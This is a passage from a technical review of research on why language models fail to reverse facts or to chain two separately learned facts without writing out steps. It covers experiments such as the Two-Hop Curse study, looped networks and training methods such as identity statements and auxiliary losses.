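| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column matters most. These models could still use context from both directions and had the source in their input in every sentence, but they never had to predict it. On the artificial facts, where the researchers tried every combination of blanks, the left-to-right model needed little more than practice at predicting the source. The masked model succeeded reliably only when training sometimes blanked out the source and sometimes the other entity.

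Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a masked model on facts of the form "A > B" without ever masking B, so the model saw B in every example but used it only to predict the other tokens. When they then asked for B after "A >", the model scored 0 percent, even though this was the forward direction. They point out that because instruction tuning trains the model to predict only the response tokens, a fact that appears only in the user's question may shape the model's replies without the model being able to state it.

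The identity bridge meets the requirement in an unusual way, because its training data includes Alice as an answer but never as the answer to a question about Bob. This may be why it works less reliably than methods that train the missing prediction itself. Masked training doesn't guarantee success either. In Seo and Lim's parent and child experiments, small models trained without any parent-to-child answers stayed below 3 percent, including those that learned to fill blanks in any order.

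### Two entries or one fact

A model that answers both "Alice's husband is" and "Bob's wife is" might hold one fact about the couple that it can reach from either name, or two facts, one leading from Alice to Bob and the other from Bob to Alice. Accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases, so Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the hidden states from which their successful models produced each answer. They reasoned that if a model held one fact, the states for its two directions should be closer to each other than to the states for unrelated facts. For 20 facts, they found that the states were no closer.

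They also tested whether a model had a general way of getting from a fact to its reverse. They subtracted the state for each reverse fact from the state for the forward one and trained a linear classifier to distinguish these differences from those between separate facts. The classifier could not distinguish a fact's own reverse from an unrelated fact in the left-to-right model, and in the masked model it confused the reverse with other facts about the same source.

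Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that both training methods probably store the two directions as separate entries. The evidence is indirect, because a linear classifier would miss a more complicated connection, and the two states lead to different answers, so some distance between them would be expected even if they drew on the same stored fact. The models had learned more than that the two names go together, since after learning that femp are more dangerous than glon, they did not answer "femp" when asked what glon are more dangerous than.

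A model that stores the two directions of a fact as separate entries can answer both questions, but correcting one entry does not change the other. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) reports that when editors built for ordinary models change individual facts in a trained model, they change the answer to the original question but improve accuracy on reverse questions by less than three percentage points. Guo, Mao and Guo found that in masked diffusion models, the internal cue for looking up a fact depends on the entity in the question, the wording of the relation and the direction. Their editor therefore writes one change for the forward direction and at least one more for the reverse. On a set of reverse questions, it raised accuracy from 22.4 to 63.2 percent in one model and from 20.3 to 83.6 percent in another.

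*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* seems to point the other way, since it describes a stored association that serves two word orders. In a one-layer masked model, the support that a visible token B gives to filling a blank with A is

α × Y[A, B]

where Y[A, B] is a stored weight that doesn't depend on where the tokens stand, and α is the attention that the blank pays to B, which does. Filling the blank in "___ is B" raises Y[A, B], and "B is ___" can then use the same weight. In a test on sequences of 20 tokens, such a model trained in one order scored 56 percent in the other, while an ordinary left-to-right model scored 0. The masked model scored 99.5 percent with a design in which position affects attention only by a fixed offset, and 28 percent with one that mixes position into the stored content.

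The two findings are compatible. In both sentences with blanks, the model has to fill in A when B is visible, so it shares only the B-to-A direction of the fact across the two word orders. Going from A to B uses a different weight, Y[B, A]. A masked model learns both weights because each name is blanked out in turn during training.

*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) makes the strongest case that a model can learn a fact as one unit. Wang and Sun trained standard transformers from scratch on invented facts in which each person was a single symbol with its own trainable vector. The models saw both directions of the facts about one group of people and only one direction for another group. On the missing directions, the average reciprocal rank of the correct answer was between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means it always came first. When each person instead had a two-token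 name, like a first name and a surname, accuracy fell to 0.0 percent.

One proposed explanation for the failure is binding, a term from cognitive science for how a mind or network combines scattered information into one concept. A transformer recognizes a name it reads in its lower layers and assembles a name it is about to write in its upper layers. Nothing in training forces it to use the same internal representation of "Alice" for both. When each person was represented by a single vector, that vector served for both reading and writing.

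Names that overlap create a further difficulty, which Wang and Sun call entanglement. Suppose the vectors a and b represent two people, and their names produce the patterns of activity α and β in the layer below. One training step of size η changes a by

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b

The first term is what the model should learn about a. The second comes from what it is learning about b and grows with the overlap between their patterns, which might be larger for two people with the same surname.

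Wang and Sun then built a model that predicts the vector of the next concept instead of the next token. It learned to reverse facts, though less well as they added layers or let more people share a name. Replacing part of the recognition stage with a memory layer, which gives each name almost its own storage slot, improved the results considerably. The memory layer did not help a standard transformer, so separating the names helps only once the model treats a person as the same concept in both roles.

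Wang and Sun present this as an incomplete solution. They had to tell the model where in the text each concept was, and their memory layer works because every name in their data belongs to exactly one person. They expect the layer to hinder learning when two expressions refer to the same thing, which is common in ordinary text, as with "Daphne Barrington" and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'".

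## Can a model combine two separately learned facts without writing out the steps?

A two-hop question uses facts in the direction the model learned them, so the model doesn't have to reverse anything. Suppose a model has learned "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". Models recall facts well in this forward direction, but to answer "Where was Russ's spouse born?", the model must also join the two facts. If it answers without writing out the steps, it must get from Russ to Hay inside the network and then use Hay to find the city, although the name of this bridge entity appears in neither the question nor the answer.

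In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues proposed a way to measure how often models fail at this. Take all the two-hop questions for which a model knows both of the underlying facts. The compositionality gap is the share of these that it still gets wrong:

gap = 1 − (both facts and the two-hop answer right) / (both facts right)

If a model knows both facts for 100 two-hop questions and answers 40 of them correctly, its gap is 60 percent. Press and colleagues used questions about celebrities to measure the gap in GPT-3 models. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) found it in newer models too, on tasks such as giving the birth year of a book's author. The gap was 72 percent in the smallest Llama 3 model, which has a billion weights, and 39 percent in the largest, which has 405 billion. Even OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, had a gap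 of 18 percent.

The measure counts every correct answer as a success at combining facts, but a model may have seen the answer in its training data. To check for this, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked inside Llama 2 models in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". Describing a person indirectly, as this prompt does with Stevie Wonder, made the person's name more prominent in the hidden states about 70 percent of the time. Strengthening this signal brought the model's answer closer to the one it gave when the prompt named the person directly in 60 percent of cases. Both effects occurred together about 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. So the models often identified the person described but used that information less reliably.

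A model can also answer correctly without a detectable intermediate step. When Llama 3 correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, Khandelwal and Pavlick found no sign of the director in its hidden states. They could, however, read the English opposite of a word from its hidden states when it translated that opposite into Spanish.

### Removing the shortcuts

Scarlett Johansson was born in 1984, the year the United States hosted the Summer Olympics. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in her birth year might answer correctly without combining these facts, either because her name and "United States" occur together in many texts or because the United States is a good guess for many questions about countries. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, checked Press's celebrity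 questions against a large public collection of training text. For 85.3 percent of the questions, the celebrity and the answer appeared together somewhere in the collection.

They then built a test, SOCRATES, that excludes such shortcuts as far as possible. They searched 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared in the same document. They also dropped questions in which a name gives away the bridge entity, as "University of Washington" gives away the country. This left 7,232 questions. They then asked each model a version that replaced the name with "the person", and discarded any question it still got right. They also discarded any answer in which the model wrote down the intermediate step.

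Among the remaining questions for which the model knew both facts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 8.4 percent correctly and GPT-4o 7.6 percent, the best results of the 41 models tested, all from 2024 or earlier. With chain of thought, GPT-4o reached 92.8 percent. Models scored about three times as high on a comparison set that had the same mix of question types as SOCRATES but lacked its controls.

GPT-4o answered 84.5 percent of the questions correctly when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5.7 percent when it was a year. The overall score mostly reflects years, because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge entity and only 166 have a country. Yang and colleagues speculate that models do well with countries because pretraining texts more often present facts about a country together, or already combined. If so, the high score is due more to the training text than to a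 general ability to join facts.

Some of the successes do look like reasoning. The developers of OLMo 7B, a small open model, publish its pretraining data in order, so Yang and colleagues could confirm that the two ends of a question never appeared in the same training sequence. OLMo learned both facts for 110 two-hop questions where it was unlikely to be guessing, and at some point in training it answered 13 of those questions correctly. In 12 of the 13 cases, it learned the single facts before it could combine them. Newer models do much better on facts from pretraining. On another set of two-hop questions, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports 60 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, against 9.7 percent for GPT-4.

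### Invented couples

Outsiders can't search the training data of most models, so no filter on natural facts is completely reliable. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem in *The Two-Hop Curse* by inventing 693 triplets, each consisting of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birth city. The names, such as Russ, Hay and Showing, are odd because the researchers chose ones that are a single token long.

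For 450 of the triplets, the training data contained four kinds of question with answers: who the person's spouse is, where the spouse was born, the two-hop question with the steps written out, and the two-hop question with an immediate answer. For the other 243 it contained only the two single facts. With 30 wordings of each item, this comes to

450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580 training examples.

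The 450 triplets were meant to teach the model how to combine such facts. Two-hop questions about the other 243 then tested whether it could do so, since no text stated where those people's spouses were born. To name the right city more often than chance, the model would have to combine the two facts.

Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The models recalled the single facts and answered the new two-hop questions well when they wrote out the steps, although GPT-4o did worse on these questions than the smaller GPT-4o mini. Without written steps, all four stayed at chance, which is close to zero because there were so many possible cities. For the two open models, the researchers also restricted the output to cities from the test set to rule out failures caused by answering in the wrong form.

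To check for partial learning, as in the reversal experiments, the researchers compared the loss on the correct city with the loss on a city chosen at random from the other test answers. A model that had learned anything about the combination would have had a lower loss on the correct city. In both Llama and Qwen, the two losses stayed nearly identical throughout training.

The training data included 13,500 immediate answers to two-hop questions, so lack of practice in answering at once doesn't explain this. A model can learn those answers without combining anything, by storing the birthplace of each person's spouse as a separate fact. When the researchers removed either the examples with written steps or all the two-hop examples from Llama's training data, immediate answers remained at chance. But accuracy with written steps fell considerably, so the models' success with chain of thought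 was partly due to practice.

The researchers tested single facts with the same questions used in training, so perfect recall is weaker evidence than it sounds. But the answers with written steps show that the models could retrieve the facts in other settings, since a model that had written "Hay" could then name the right city.

### Attempts to force the connection

Each layer of a network can use only what lower layers have produced. If a network stores "Russ's spouse is Hay" in its upper layers and "Hay was born in Showing" in its lower ones, it identifies Hay only after the layers that could have looked up the city. Balesni and colleagues point out that this can't be the whole explanation, because if training put facts in layers at random, the first fact would be below the second in about half of the pairs. Accuracy should then be around 50 percent, or higher if the network stores some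 facts in more than one place.

They tested the idea anyway. They taught Llama the spouse facts by training only layers 0 to 12, then the birthplace facts by training only layers 12 to 24, and finally the two-hop questions by training every layer. They ran this cycle twice so the model would not forget the earlier stages. As a control, they ran the same stages with every layer trainable throughout. Training the facts into layers in the right order did not produce two-hop reasoning.

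The other intervention gave the model feedback on the missing step. The ordinary loss rewards the right city no matter how the model arrives at it, so the researchers added a term that rewards finding the bridge entity:

loss = ordinary loss + c × auxiliary loss

The researchers applied the auxiliary loss to one hidden state, at layer 10 of 32, on the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge entity. In "Who is the spouse of the singer of the song Imagine?", this is the last token of "Imagine". In one version, they ran the network's final prediction step on this state, as if it came from the last layer, and penalized the model if the result was not the bridge entity's name. In the other, they penalized the model if the state did not resemble the vector that represents that name at the network's input. They tried several values of c and kept the best for each version.

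The auxiliary loss fell to zero on the training questions but stayed near chance on new ones. The network had apparently memorized the bridge entity for each training question instead of learning to look it up. Accuracy on the two-hop questions did not improve.

The hidden state never came to represent Hay on the new questions, so the experiment can't show whether a model that had found Hay in its middle layers would have gone on to Showing. Balesni and colleagues note that their extra term rewards the model for identifying the bridge entity but not for using it. Rewarding its use would require second-order gradients, which are hard to compute when training is spread over many processors.

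### Facts that appear together

Llama could answer two-hop questions without writing out the steps when the two facts had appeared in the same training document. In one experiment, the researchers put both facts about a couple in one document, with the marriage before the birthplace, and left the rest of the set-up unchanged. Llama then answered questions about the 243 held-out triplets more accurately than chance.

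That success may not come from combining the two facts. When the model learns to predict "Showing" in such a document, "Russ" is among the words before it, so training also strengthens a direct link from Russ to Showing. The model can then answer the two-hop question without using Hay. Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation, and SOCRATES was designed to exclude this kind of shortcut.

They also separated the two facts with other material. Sentences about the couple's heights and climbing trips made little difference. Facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, though it remained above chance. With ten other couples in between, accuracy fell to chance, but the loss on the correct city was still lower than on a random one. This small advantage could arise without reasoning, since a weak link from Russ to every city in his document would favor Showing over cities from other documents.

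In another experiment, Llama received no fine-tuning. The prompt listed the facts about eleven couples in random order, followed by a two-hop question about one of them. Llama could answer some of these questions without writing out the steps. It had no stored link from Russ to Showing, but it also didn't have to retrieve either fact from its weights, just as GPT-3 didn't have to when it reversed a fact stated in its prompt.

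Balesni and colleagues first suspected that success on natural facts had a similar origin. They tested commercial and open models on 71,569 two-hop questions about real people, places and works, counting only questions for which the model knew both facts. Without written steps, Llama 3.1 405B scored zero in about half of the question categories. With written steps, it had some success in most of them. They proposed that models could answer without written steps in the categories whose facts tend to appear together on the web, but they did not test this.

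### An invented person and a real place

The final version of the study tested whether a model can combine a newly taught fact with one it learned in pretraining, which should fail if models can never combine separately learned facts. The researchers taught the model what they call semi-synthetic facts, which connect invented people to real things. For example, Zara Hughes-Marsjanska works at a particular bridge, so the bridge entity here is an actual bridge. The two-hop question asks which city the bridge where she works is in. The model knows the bridge from pretraining, but no text connects her to the city.

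The model recalled the invented facts more than 99 percent of the time. When the question named the real thing, the model gave the right property, such as the city, about 65 percent of the time. It answered about 20 percent of the two-hop questions correctly.

To see how good or bad that is, compare it with a model that succeeds whenever it has both facts. If knowing one fact is independent of knowing the other, such a model would score

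0.99 × 0.65 ≈ 0.64, or 64 percent.

The assumption of independence hardly matters, because the model lacks at most 1 percent of the invented facts and so must have both facts for 64 to 65 percent of the questions, however its errors are distributed. It combined them on about 31 percent of those questions (20/64), a compositionality gap of about 69 percent. The true gap may be somewhat larger, because some correct answers could be lucky guesses. Results also varied widely with the type of thing involved.

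Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, repeated the test, which has 18 sets of 20 invented facts and 1,380 two-hop questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B answered 17 percent of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with 67 percent when the question named the real thing. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 11 and 66 percent. The auxiliary losses that Balesni and colleagues had tried also made little difference here, but Shi raised Llama's score to 49 percent by training the hidden state toward a different target.

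So a model can combine a new fact with an old one without writing out the steps, but it usually doesn't. Of these experiments, this mixed case is the closest to training a model on a described value. A developer who trains a model on "Larkspur protects people's privacy" is adding a new fact about an unfamiliar name and relying on what the model already knows about privacy. The two-hop question is an easier test, though, because it asks for the connection directly, while a request to tell a client why a meeting has moved doesn't ask the model to think about privacy.

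It is less clear why a real bridge works better than an invented spouse. The real bridge has appeared in many pretraining texts and in many roles, while Hay appears in only two facts. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the network represents a name differently when producing it than when looking up something about it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a related pattern, in which models combined facts reliably only if the second fact resembled those in their training.

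### Why the title changed

The study first appeared in November 2024 as *The Two-Hop Curse: LLMs trained on A→B, B→C fail to learn A→C*. In that version, the researchers presented the result on invented couples as a complete failure to combine separately learned facts, and conjectured that this might be a fundamental limitation of language models, comparable to the reversal curse. They later added a notice that new evidence contradicted parts of this interpretation, and advised readers to wait for a revision before building on the paper. They published the revision in September 2025 as *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*.

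The 20 percent score on semi-synthetic facts contradicted the old title, because a model that couldn't combine separately learned facts would have scored at chance. The general claim therefore had to be dropped, along with the suggestion that models succeed on natural facts only because those facts appeared together in training. The results for the invented couples still hold. When both facts were synthetic and came from separate documents, none of the four models showed any sign of combining them without written steps, and neither intervention changed that.

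Nobody has shown that this remaining failure would persist under more natural training. Earlier work on small transformers found that whether a network learns to combine facts or memorizes the answers depends on how many two-hop examples it sees for each single fact. Balesni and colleagues kept that ratio fixed, with each spouse appearing in two single facts and at most one two-hop fact, and they fine-tuned the models on far less varied text than a pretraining set contains. They now conclude that tests on natural facts can overstate latent reasoning because models can use shortcuts, and that tests on invented facts can understate it because real models learn most of what they know in other ways.

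More than a year after the original claim was revised, Shi still uses "two-hop curse" for the weaker failure, in which a model can state a new fact but seldom uses it to reach another.

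## Why can a model state a new fact yet fail to use it in a second step?

To answer "Where was Russ's spouse born?" in one forward pass, a network has to retrieve the spouse, Hay, in its lower layers and then Hay's birthplace, Showing, in its higher layers. It fails if it retrieves Hay in too high a layer, if it represents Hay in a form the higher layers can't use, or if those layers don't store Hay's birthplace. Small models trained from scratch seem to fail mainly because their higher layers don't store the birthplace. Pretrained models that learn the spouse fact by fine-tuning seem to fail mainly because they represent Hay in a form the higher layers can't use.

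### One question, layer by layer

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, from August 2026, traces such a question through an eight-layer transformer that the researchers trained from scratch. The training data held 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities, and every entity and relation was a single token. The question about Russ would be three tokens, "Russ", "spouse" and "birthplace", and the network would have to produce "Showing" next. (The names are only for illustration, since the real tokens were numbered symbols.) The data also held 273,600 two-hop questions with their answers. The researchers kept 5 percent of the facts out of all these questions, so those facts appeared in the training data only on their own.

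To see what the network had computed at each stage, the researchers applied its final prediction step to the intermediate states. At the token "spouse", Hay had become highly probable by layer 5. At the token "birthplace", the probability of Showing began to rise only after layer 5. They also blocked attention from "birthplace" to "spouse" in three neighboring layers at a time. Blocking it in layers 6 to 8 cut accuracy to nearly zero, but blocking it in lower layers made almost no difference. The lower layers therefore find the spouse, and the upper layers retrieve that result and look up the person's birthplace.

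The network handles the single fact "Hay, birthplace" differently. Blocking attention to "Hay" was harmful in the lower layers but had little effect in layers 6 to 8. By layer 5 the network has already found Showing, and a linear map, which can only rescale and mix the numbers in a state, reproduces the rest of the computation almost exactly.

| Layers | Work on "Hay, birthplace" | Work on "Russ, spouse, birthplace" |
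|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Find Hay's birthplace | Find Russ's spouse |
| 6 to 8 | Output the city | Find Hay's birthplace and output it |

Training on the single fact stores Hay's birthplace in the lower layers. The upper layers learn only to output a city that the lower layers have retrieved. The two-hop question requires the upper layers to retrieve the birthplace, which they were never trained to do.

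The test results fit this account. The network answered new two-hop questions perfectly when both facts had appeared in other two-hop questions during training, and it answered more than 80 percent correctly when only the birthplace fact had. When the birthplace fact had not appeared in such questions, accuracy stayed near zero, even if the spouse fact had.

A new spouse fact does little harm because, after enough training, every route to Hay ends in much the same state, so upper layers that can use Hay in one question can use Hay in another. To test this, the researchers took the network's state for Hay from a different fact that also leads to Hay and put it into the question about Russ. Early in training, this swap made the network answer wrongly. Later, the network still answered correctly, and its accuracy on new questions rose as the swap began to work. The early network was not chaining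 the two facts. Showing became probable in its layers before Hay did, which suggests that it had memorized the answers to the two-hop questions in its training data.

The researchers then trained only layers 6 to 8 of the finished network on the withheld facts, using as input the states that the network itself produces at layer 5 for Hay and for "birthplace". This training included no two-hop questions, yet accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially. In effect, the network had learned the birthplace fact a second time, in the layers where two-hop questions require it.

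### Learning each fact twice

A study from the research group EleutherAI had reached a similar conclusion by counting bits. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, started from the cheapest way to answer a question such as "Who is Bob's boss's best friend?" If f is a lookup that takes a person and a relation and returns another person, the answer is

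f(f(Bob, boss), best friend)

A transformer that has found Bob's boss in its upper layers can't go back down and apply f again. It needs a second copy of the lookup higher up:

f₂(f₁(Bob, boss), best friend)

A model could also memorize the answer to every two-hop question instead of looking up the two facts. If there are N people with R relations each, and naming one person takes log₂N bits, then one copy of the facts takes N × R × log₂N bits and the full list of two-hop answers takes N × R² × log₂N. With 1,000 people and 17 relations, this comes to about 170,000 bits for one copy of the facts, 340,000 for two copies, and 2.9 million for the list.

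Earlier work had found that a transformer can store about two bits of factual knowledge per weight. Johnston and colleagues trained networks of 250,000 to 15 million weights on facts about invented people and estimated from the loss how much each network had stored. The totals came out near two bits per weight if they assumed that a network keeps two copies of every fact. Assuming a single copy or a full list of answers didn't fit nearly as well. For networks that wrote out the intermediate person before answering, the totals fitted the assumption of a single copy.

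The estimate is rough. On single facts, the same kind of network stored about 1.6 bits per weight, and the totals for two-hop questions did not grow linearly with network size. The tests on new questions are stronger evidence. The networks saw every fact in training as a single question, but the researchers held out some two-hop questions, such as all those that used the relation "mother" in the first step. Without writing out the steps, the networks never did better than guessing on the held-out questions. They could answer a new two-hop question only if they had practiced its first fact as a first step and its second fact as a second step.

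This is stricter than the result in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, where an unpracticed spouse fact usually worked. Those gains came late in a very long training run, but the studies also differ in data and network size, so the reason for the discrepancy is unclear. The studies also disagree about the networks' hidden states. Johnston and colleagues trained linear classifiers to find the intermediate person there, and the classifiers did no better in networks that could chain facts than in networks that had memorized answers. The evidence that each fact needs two copies is therefore stronger than the evidence about how the copies work.

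Training data can also keep a small network from learning the facts. Johnston and colleagues trained some networks on people with only four relations, with ten two-hop questions for every single-fact question. In this setup, improving on one two-hop answer reduced the total loss 2.5 times as much as improving on one fact. Memorizing two-hop answers used up the networks' capacity, leaving none for the facts needed to work them out. The networks could not answer any two-hop question that was missing from their training data.

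### Looped networks

If a network fails because it can't go back to its lower layers, one remedy is to run the same layers more than once, using the output of the first pass as the input of the second. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* tested a looped network like this, in which four layers ran twice. Such a network needs to store Hay's birthplace only once, because the layers that store it run again.

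The second pass can use the copy only if Hay arrives in the form those layers learned to process from ordinary input. Sharing the layers pushes the network toward this during training. In the looped network, the state for Hay found from "Russ, spouse" just after the middle of the computation had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the state for the written token "Hay" at the bottom (1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated). In the ordinary network, the similarity was about 0.

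Across two network designs and two kinds of data, looped networks correctly answered 74 to 97 percent of questions where only the second fact was unpracticed and 54 to 84 percent where both were. With ordinary training, accuracy on both sets of questions was about zero. One kind of data was natural-language questions built from Wikidata, so the gains don't depend on numbered symbols. They do depend on size, since a looped network with two layers run twice reached only about 10 percent when both facts were unpracticed.

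*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, November 2026) reports a very different result for a plain looped network. Zhang and Chen invented two separate groups of 500 entities and taught their networks 5,000 facts about each group, but wrote two-hop sentences only about the first. The looped network correctly answered at most 1.2 percent of two-hop questions about the second group. So did an ordinary eight-layer transformer and DiscoLoop, a design from earlier in 2026 that adds the network's own predictions back into its states between passes.

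The most likely reason for the difference is the number of worked examples. Zhang and Chen trained on two sentences with two hops for each fact about the first group, and doubling that number did not help. The looped networks in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* trained on about 7 for each fact that appeared in two-hop questions. Zhang and Chen cite two other successes with looped networks, which used about 7 and 13 per fact. A loop lets a network reuse one copy of a fact, but the network does so only after training on many examples that chain other facts.

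Zhang and Chen's own design, Baton, needs less practice because it fixes the form of the handover. Between the passes, the network predicts a next token in the usual way, and Baton converts the prediction back into an input:

input to second pass = Σᵥ p(v) × vector(v)

Here p(v) is the probability the network gives token v, and vector(v) is v's input vector. If nearly all the probability is on "Hay", the second pass receives almost the same input as if "Hay" were in the text. When training scored only the answers, the best variant reached 99 percent on the second group.

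To separate finding the bridge entity from passing it on, they ran a test that passed on the hidden state itself, rescaled to the usual size of an input vector, instead of converting the prediction into a word's vector. The network still identified the right bridge entity for at least 99.9 percent of the questions, but its accuracy on them fell to about 2 percent. It found Hay in time, but the layers doing the second lookup could not use Hay in that form.

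### Training on every word

Controlled studies of two-hop questions usually compute the training loss only on the answer. Language models train on every word, and Zhang and Chen built Baton to find out whether the difference matters. When the loss covered every word of two-hop sentences such as "Russ's spouse's birthplace is Showing", the best variant of Baton still learned to chain facts about the second group. Its accuracy averaged 78 percent at its peak but only 49 percent by the end of training, when individual runs ranged from 14 to 86 percent.

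The network became worse at using a fact as the second step of a question, even though it could still state that fact. It still answered every direct question about the second group, and in nearly every run it found the right bridge entity for at least 86 percent of the two-hop questions. Supplying the correct bridge entity by hand raised final accuracy by at most 18 points.

Zhang and Chen tried to find which words caused the decline in accuracy. Hay is Russ's spouse, so the word after "Russ's spouse's" could be any of Hay's relations. The loss on that word therefore partly rewards memorizing which relations happened to appear in the training set. They removed this reward by training on exact probabilities instead of the sampled words. Average peak accuracy rose to 93 percent, but accuracy still declined to 58 percent. It stayed at 99 to 100 percent only when they scored nothing but the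 answer in the two-hop sentences. They don't know how training on the other words lowers accuracy.

Another variant of Baton shows one way that training to predict the next word can interfere with using a fact in a second step. The state that should identify Hay sits at the point where the next word is "birthplace". Training on every word pushes that state toward predicting "birthplace", and the network never learned to answer questions about the second group. When the researchers dropped that word from the loss, average peak accuracy rose from 0 to 93 percent, though accuracy later fell to 6 percent.

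These results come from small networks and one sentence template, and natural text has far more varied contexts. But if the effect carries over, experiments that score only the answers make chaining look easier to learn and keep than it is for a real language model.

### Statements that a name is itself

An ordinary network can also learn to chain facts without any loop or two-hop examples, if its training data includes the statements that helped with reversals, such as "The name of Hay is Hay". Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, argue that the usual synthetic data never requires a network to treat Hay as the same thing when it is an answer and when it is an input. In a network trained without the identity statements, they replaced "Hay" in "Hay, birthplace" with the network's state after "Russ, spouse", and the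 network did not produce the birthplace, Showing. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves, for a simplified network, that two-hop reasoning fails without such statements and works with them, because they align the vectors for the two roles.

Networks built like GPT-2, Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma answered nearly all two-hop questions when they had identity statements for every bridge entity and the first step always used the same relation. Accuracy fell steadily as Lin and colleagues raised the number of first-step relations from one to nine. Removing a share of the identity statements also lowered accuracy by about that share.

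The decline has to do with how the repair works. Lin and colleagues analyzed a one-layer network that adds up a score from each token of the question:

score(Showing) = W[Russ, Showing] + W[spouse, Showing] + W[birthplace, Showing]

The entries for the relations mainly determine the type of answer, here a city, while the entry for Russ determines which city. Training on the single facts and the identity statements makes that entry positive, so the network links Russ directly to Showing without looking up Hay. If Russ has a spouse, a boss and a doctor born in three different cities, the entries for Russ favor all three cities, and adding a score for "spouse" does little to pick out the right one. Full-size GPT-2-type networks had similar scores and declined in a similar way. Stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights made the state after "Russ, spouse" more similar to the state for Hay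 and recovered much of the lost accuracy.

Pretrained models may take the same shortcut with natural facts. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned some on single facts about books and authors, then prompted them without mentioning the author, as in "the novel was born in the city of". For questions that a model could answer, this incomplete prompt also raised the probability of the author's birth city.

Lin and colleagues also note that pretrained models can repeat a word on request, which they regard as a kind of identity bridge that the models already have from pretraining. These models still fail most two-hop questions about new facts, so they must need something else that fine-tuning doesn't provide.

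### Copying a fact to another layer

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned six open models with one to eight billion weights on facts from a biomedical and an academic database. The facts are real, but before fine-tuning the models could answer at most 6 percent of the questions about them. In one pair of facts, the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The two-hop question is which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in the embryo. After training on 1,000 facts at once, the models recalled between 97 and 99.8 percent of them but answered only 5 to 18 percent of the two-hop questions.

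The researchers then tested whether a model that failed such a question still had the information to answer it. They ran the question, saved the model's states for the word "embryo" at one layer, and ran it again with those states copied into another layer. Copying adds no information from outside the model. They tried every pair of layers, and with the best pair for each question, accuracy rose to between 18 and 54 percent, or 2.2 to 6.2 times its original level, depending on the model and the database.

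Nearly all the useful copies went into the middle layers. Some came from late layers, as one would expect if the model works out "embryo" too late, but others came from early layers, so Dai and colleagues conclude that lateness can't be the whole explanation. In their account, fine-tuning stores a fact in layers where the model can retrieve it to answer a direct question, but not in the middle layers, where the model combines facts. This fits with *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, in which the model still didn't chain the spouse fact and the birthplace fact when the spouse fact was put in lower layers.

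The gain may be overstated, because the researchers counted a question as recovered if any pair of layers gave the right answer, and a model with 28 layers has 784 pairs to try. In a control, copying in the state for an unrelated fact raised one model's accuracy from 8 to 15 percent, compared with 44 percent for the right fact. But the control copied only between matching layers, so it had far fewer chances to succeed. The useful pairs cluster, which suggests that the gains are more than luck. Dai and colleagues describe the figures as a diagnostic upper bound.

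They also followed models through training on the facts behind a single question. In the runs that eventually answered the two-hop question, copying between some layers often made the answer available as soon as the model had memorized both facts. With a Llama model, this happened in 73 percent of such runs, while the model could answer without help in only 12 percent. Further training then gradually spread the fact to the layers that needed it. In other runs, this spread stopped short. Once a model recalls a fact correctly, the loss on it is close to zero, so further training on it barely changes the weights.

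To keep the push going, Dai and colleagues added a loss term that pulls the middle-layer state for the subject, here "embryo", toward its state higher up:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × ‖h(middle) − h(late)‖² / ‖h(late)‖²

The late state is a fixed target, and λ sets the strength of the pull toward it. On four small models, this raised two-hop accuracy from 9–13 percent to 11–19 percent. The stronger of two settings nearly doubled both Qwen models' scores and added two or three points to the Llama models' scores. The gain was consistent across all runs but small, and far below what copying the best layer for each question had achieved.

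### What the later layers receive

Shi studied a case in which the model has certainly learned the second fact. The experiments fine-tune a model to change one fact it learned in pretraining, for example that the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia instead of Russia. The model then has to name the official language of her country of citizenship. It already learned in pretraining that people in Latvia speak Latvian. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B answered "Latvia". When the fine-tuning instead changed gelato's country of origin to Portugal, the same model was asked for the capital of that country and answered "Rome".

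The models recalled the changed facts at least 97 percent of the time. Each of three models with seven or eight billion weights scored about 30 percent on 213 two-hop questions that required a changed fact and then an old one. They had scored between 51 and 54 percent on the same questions about the original facts.

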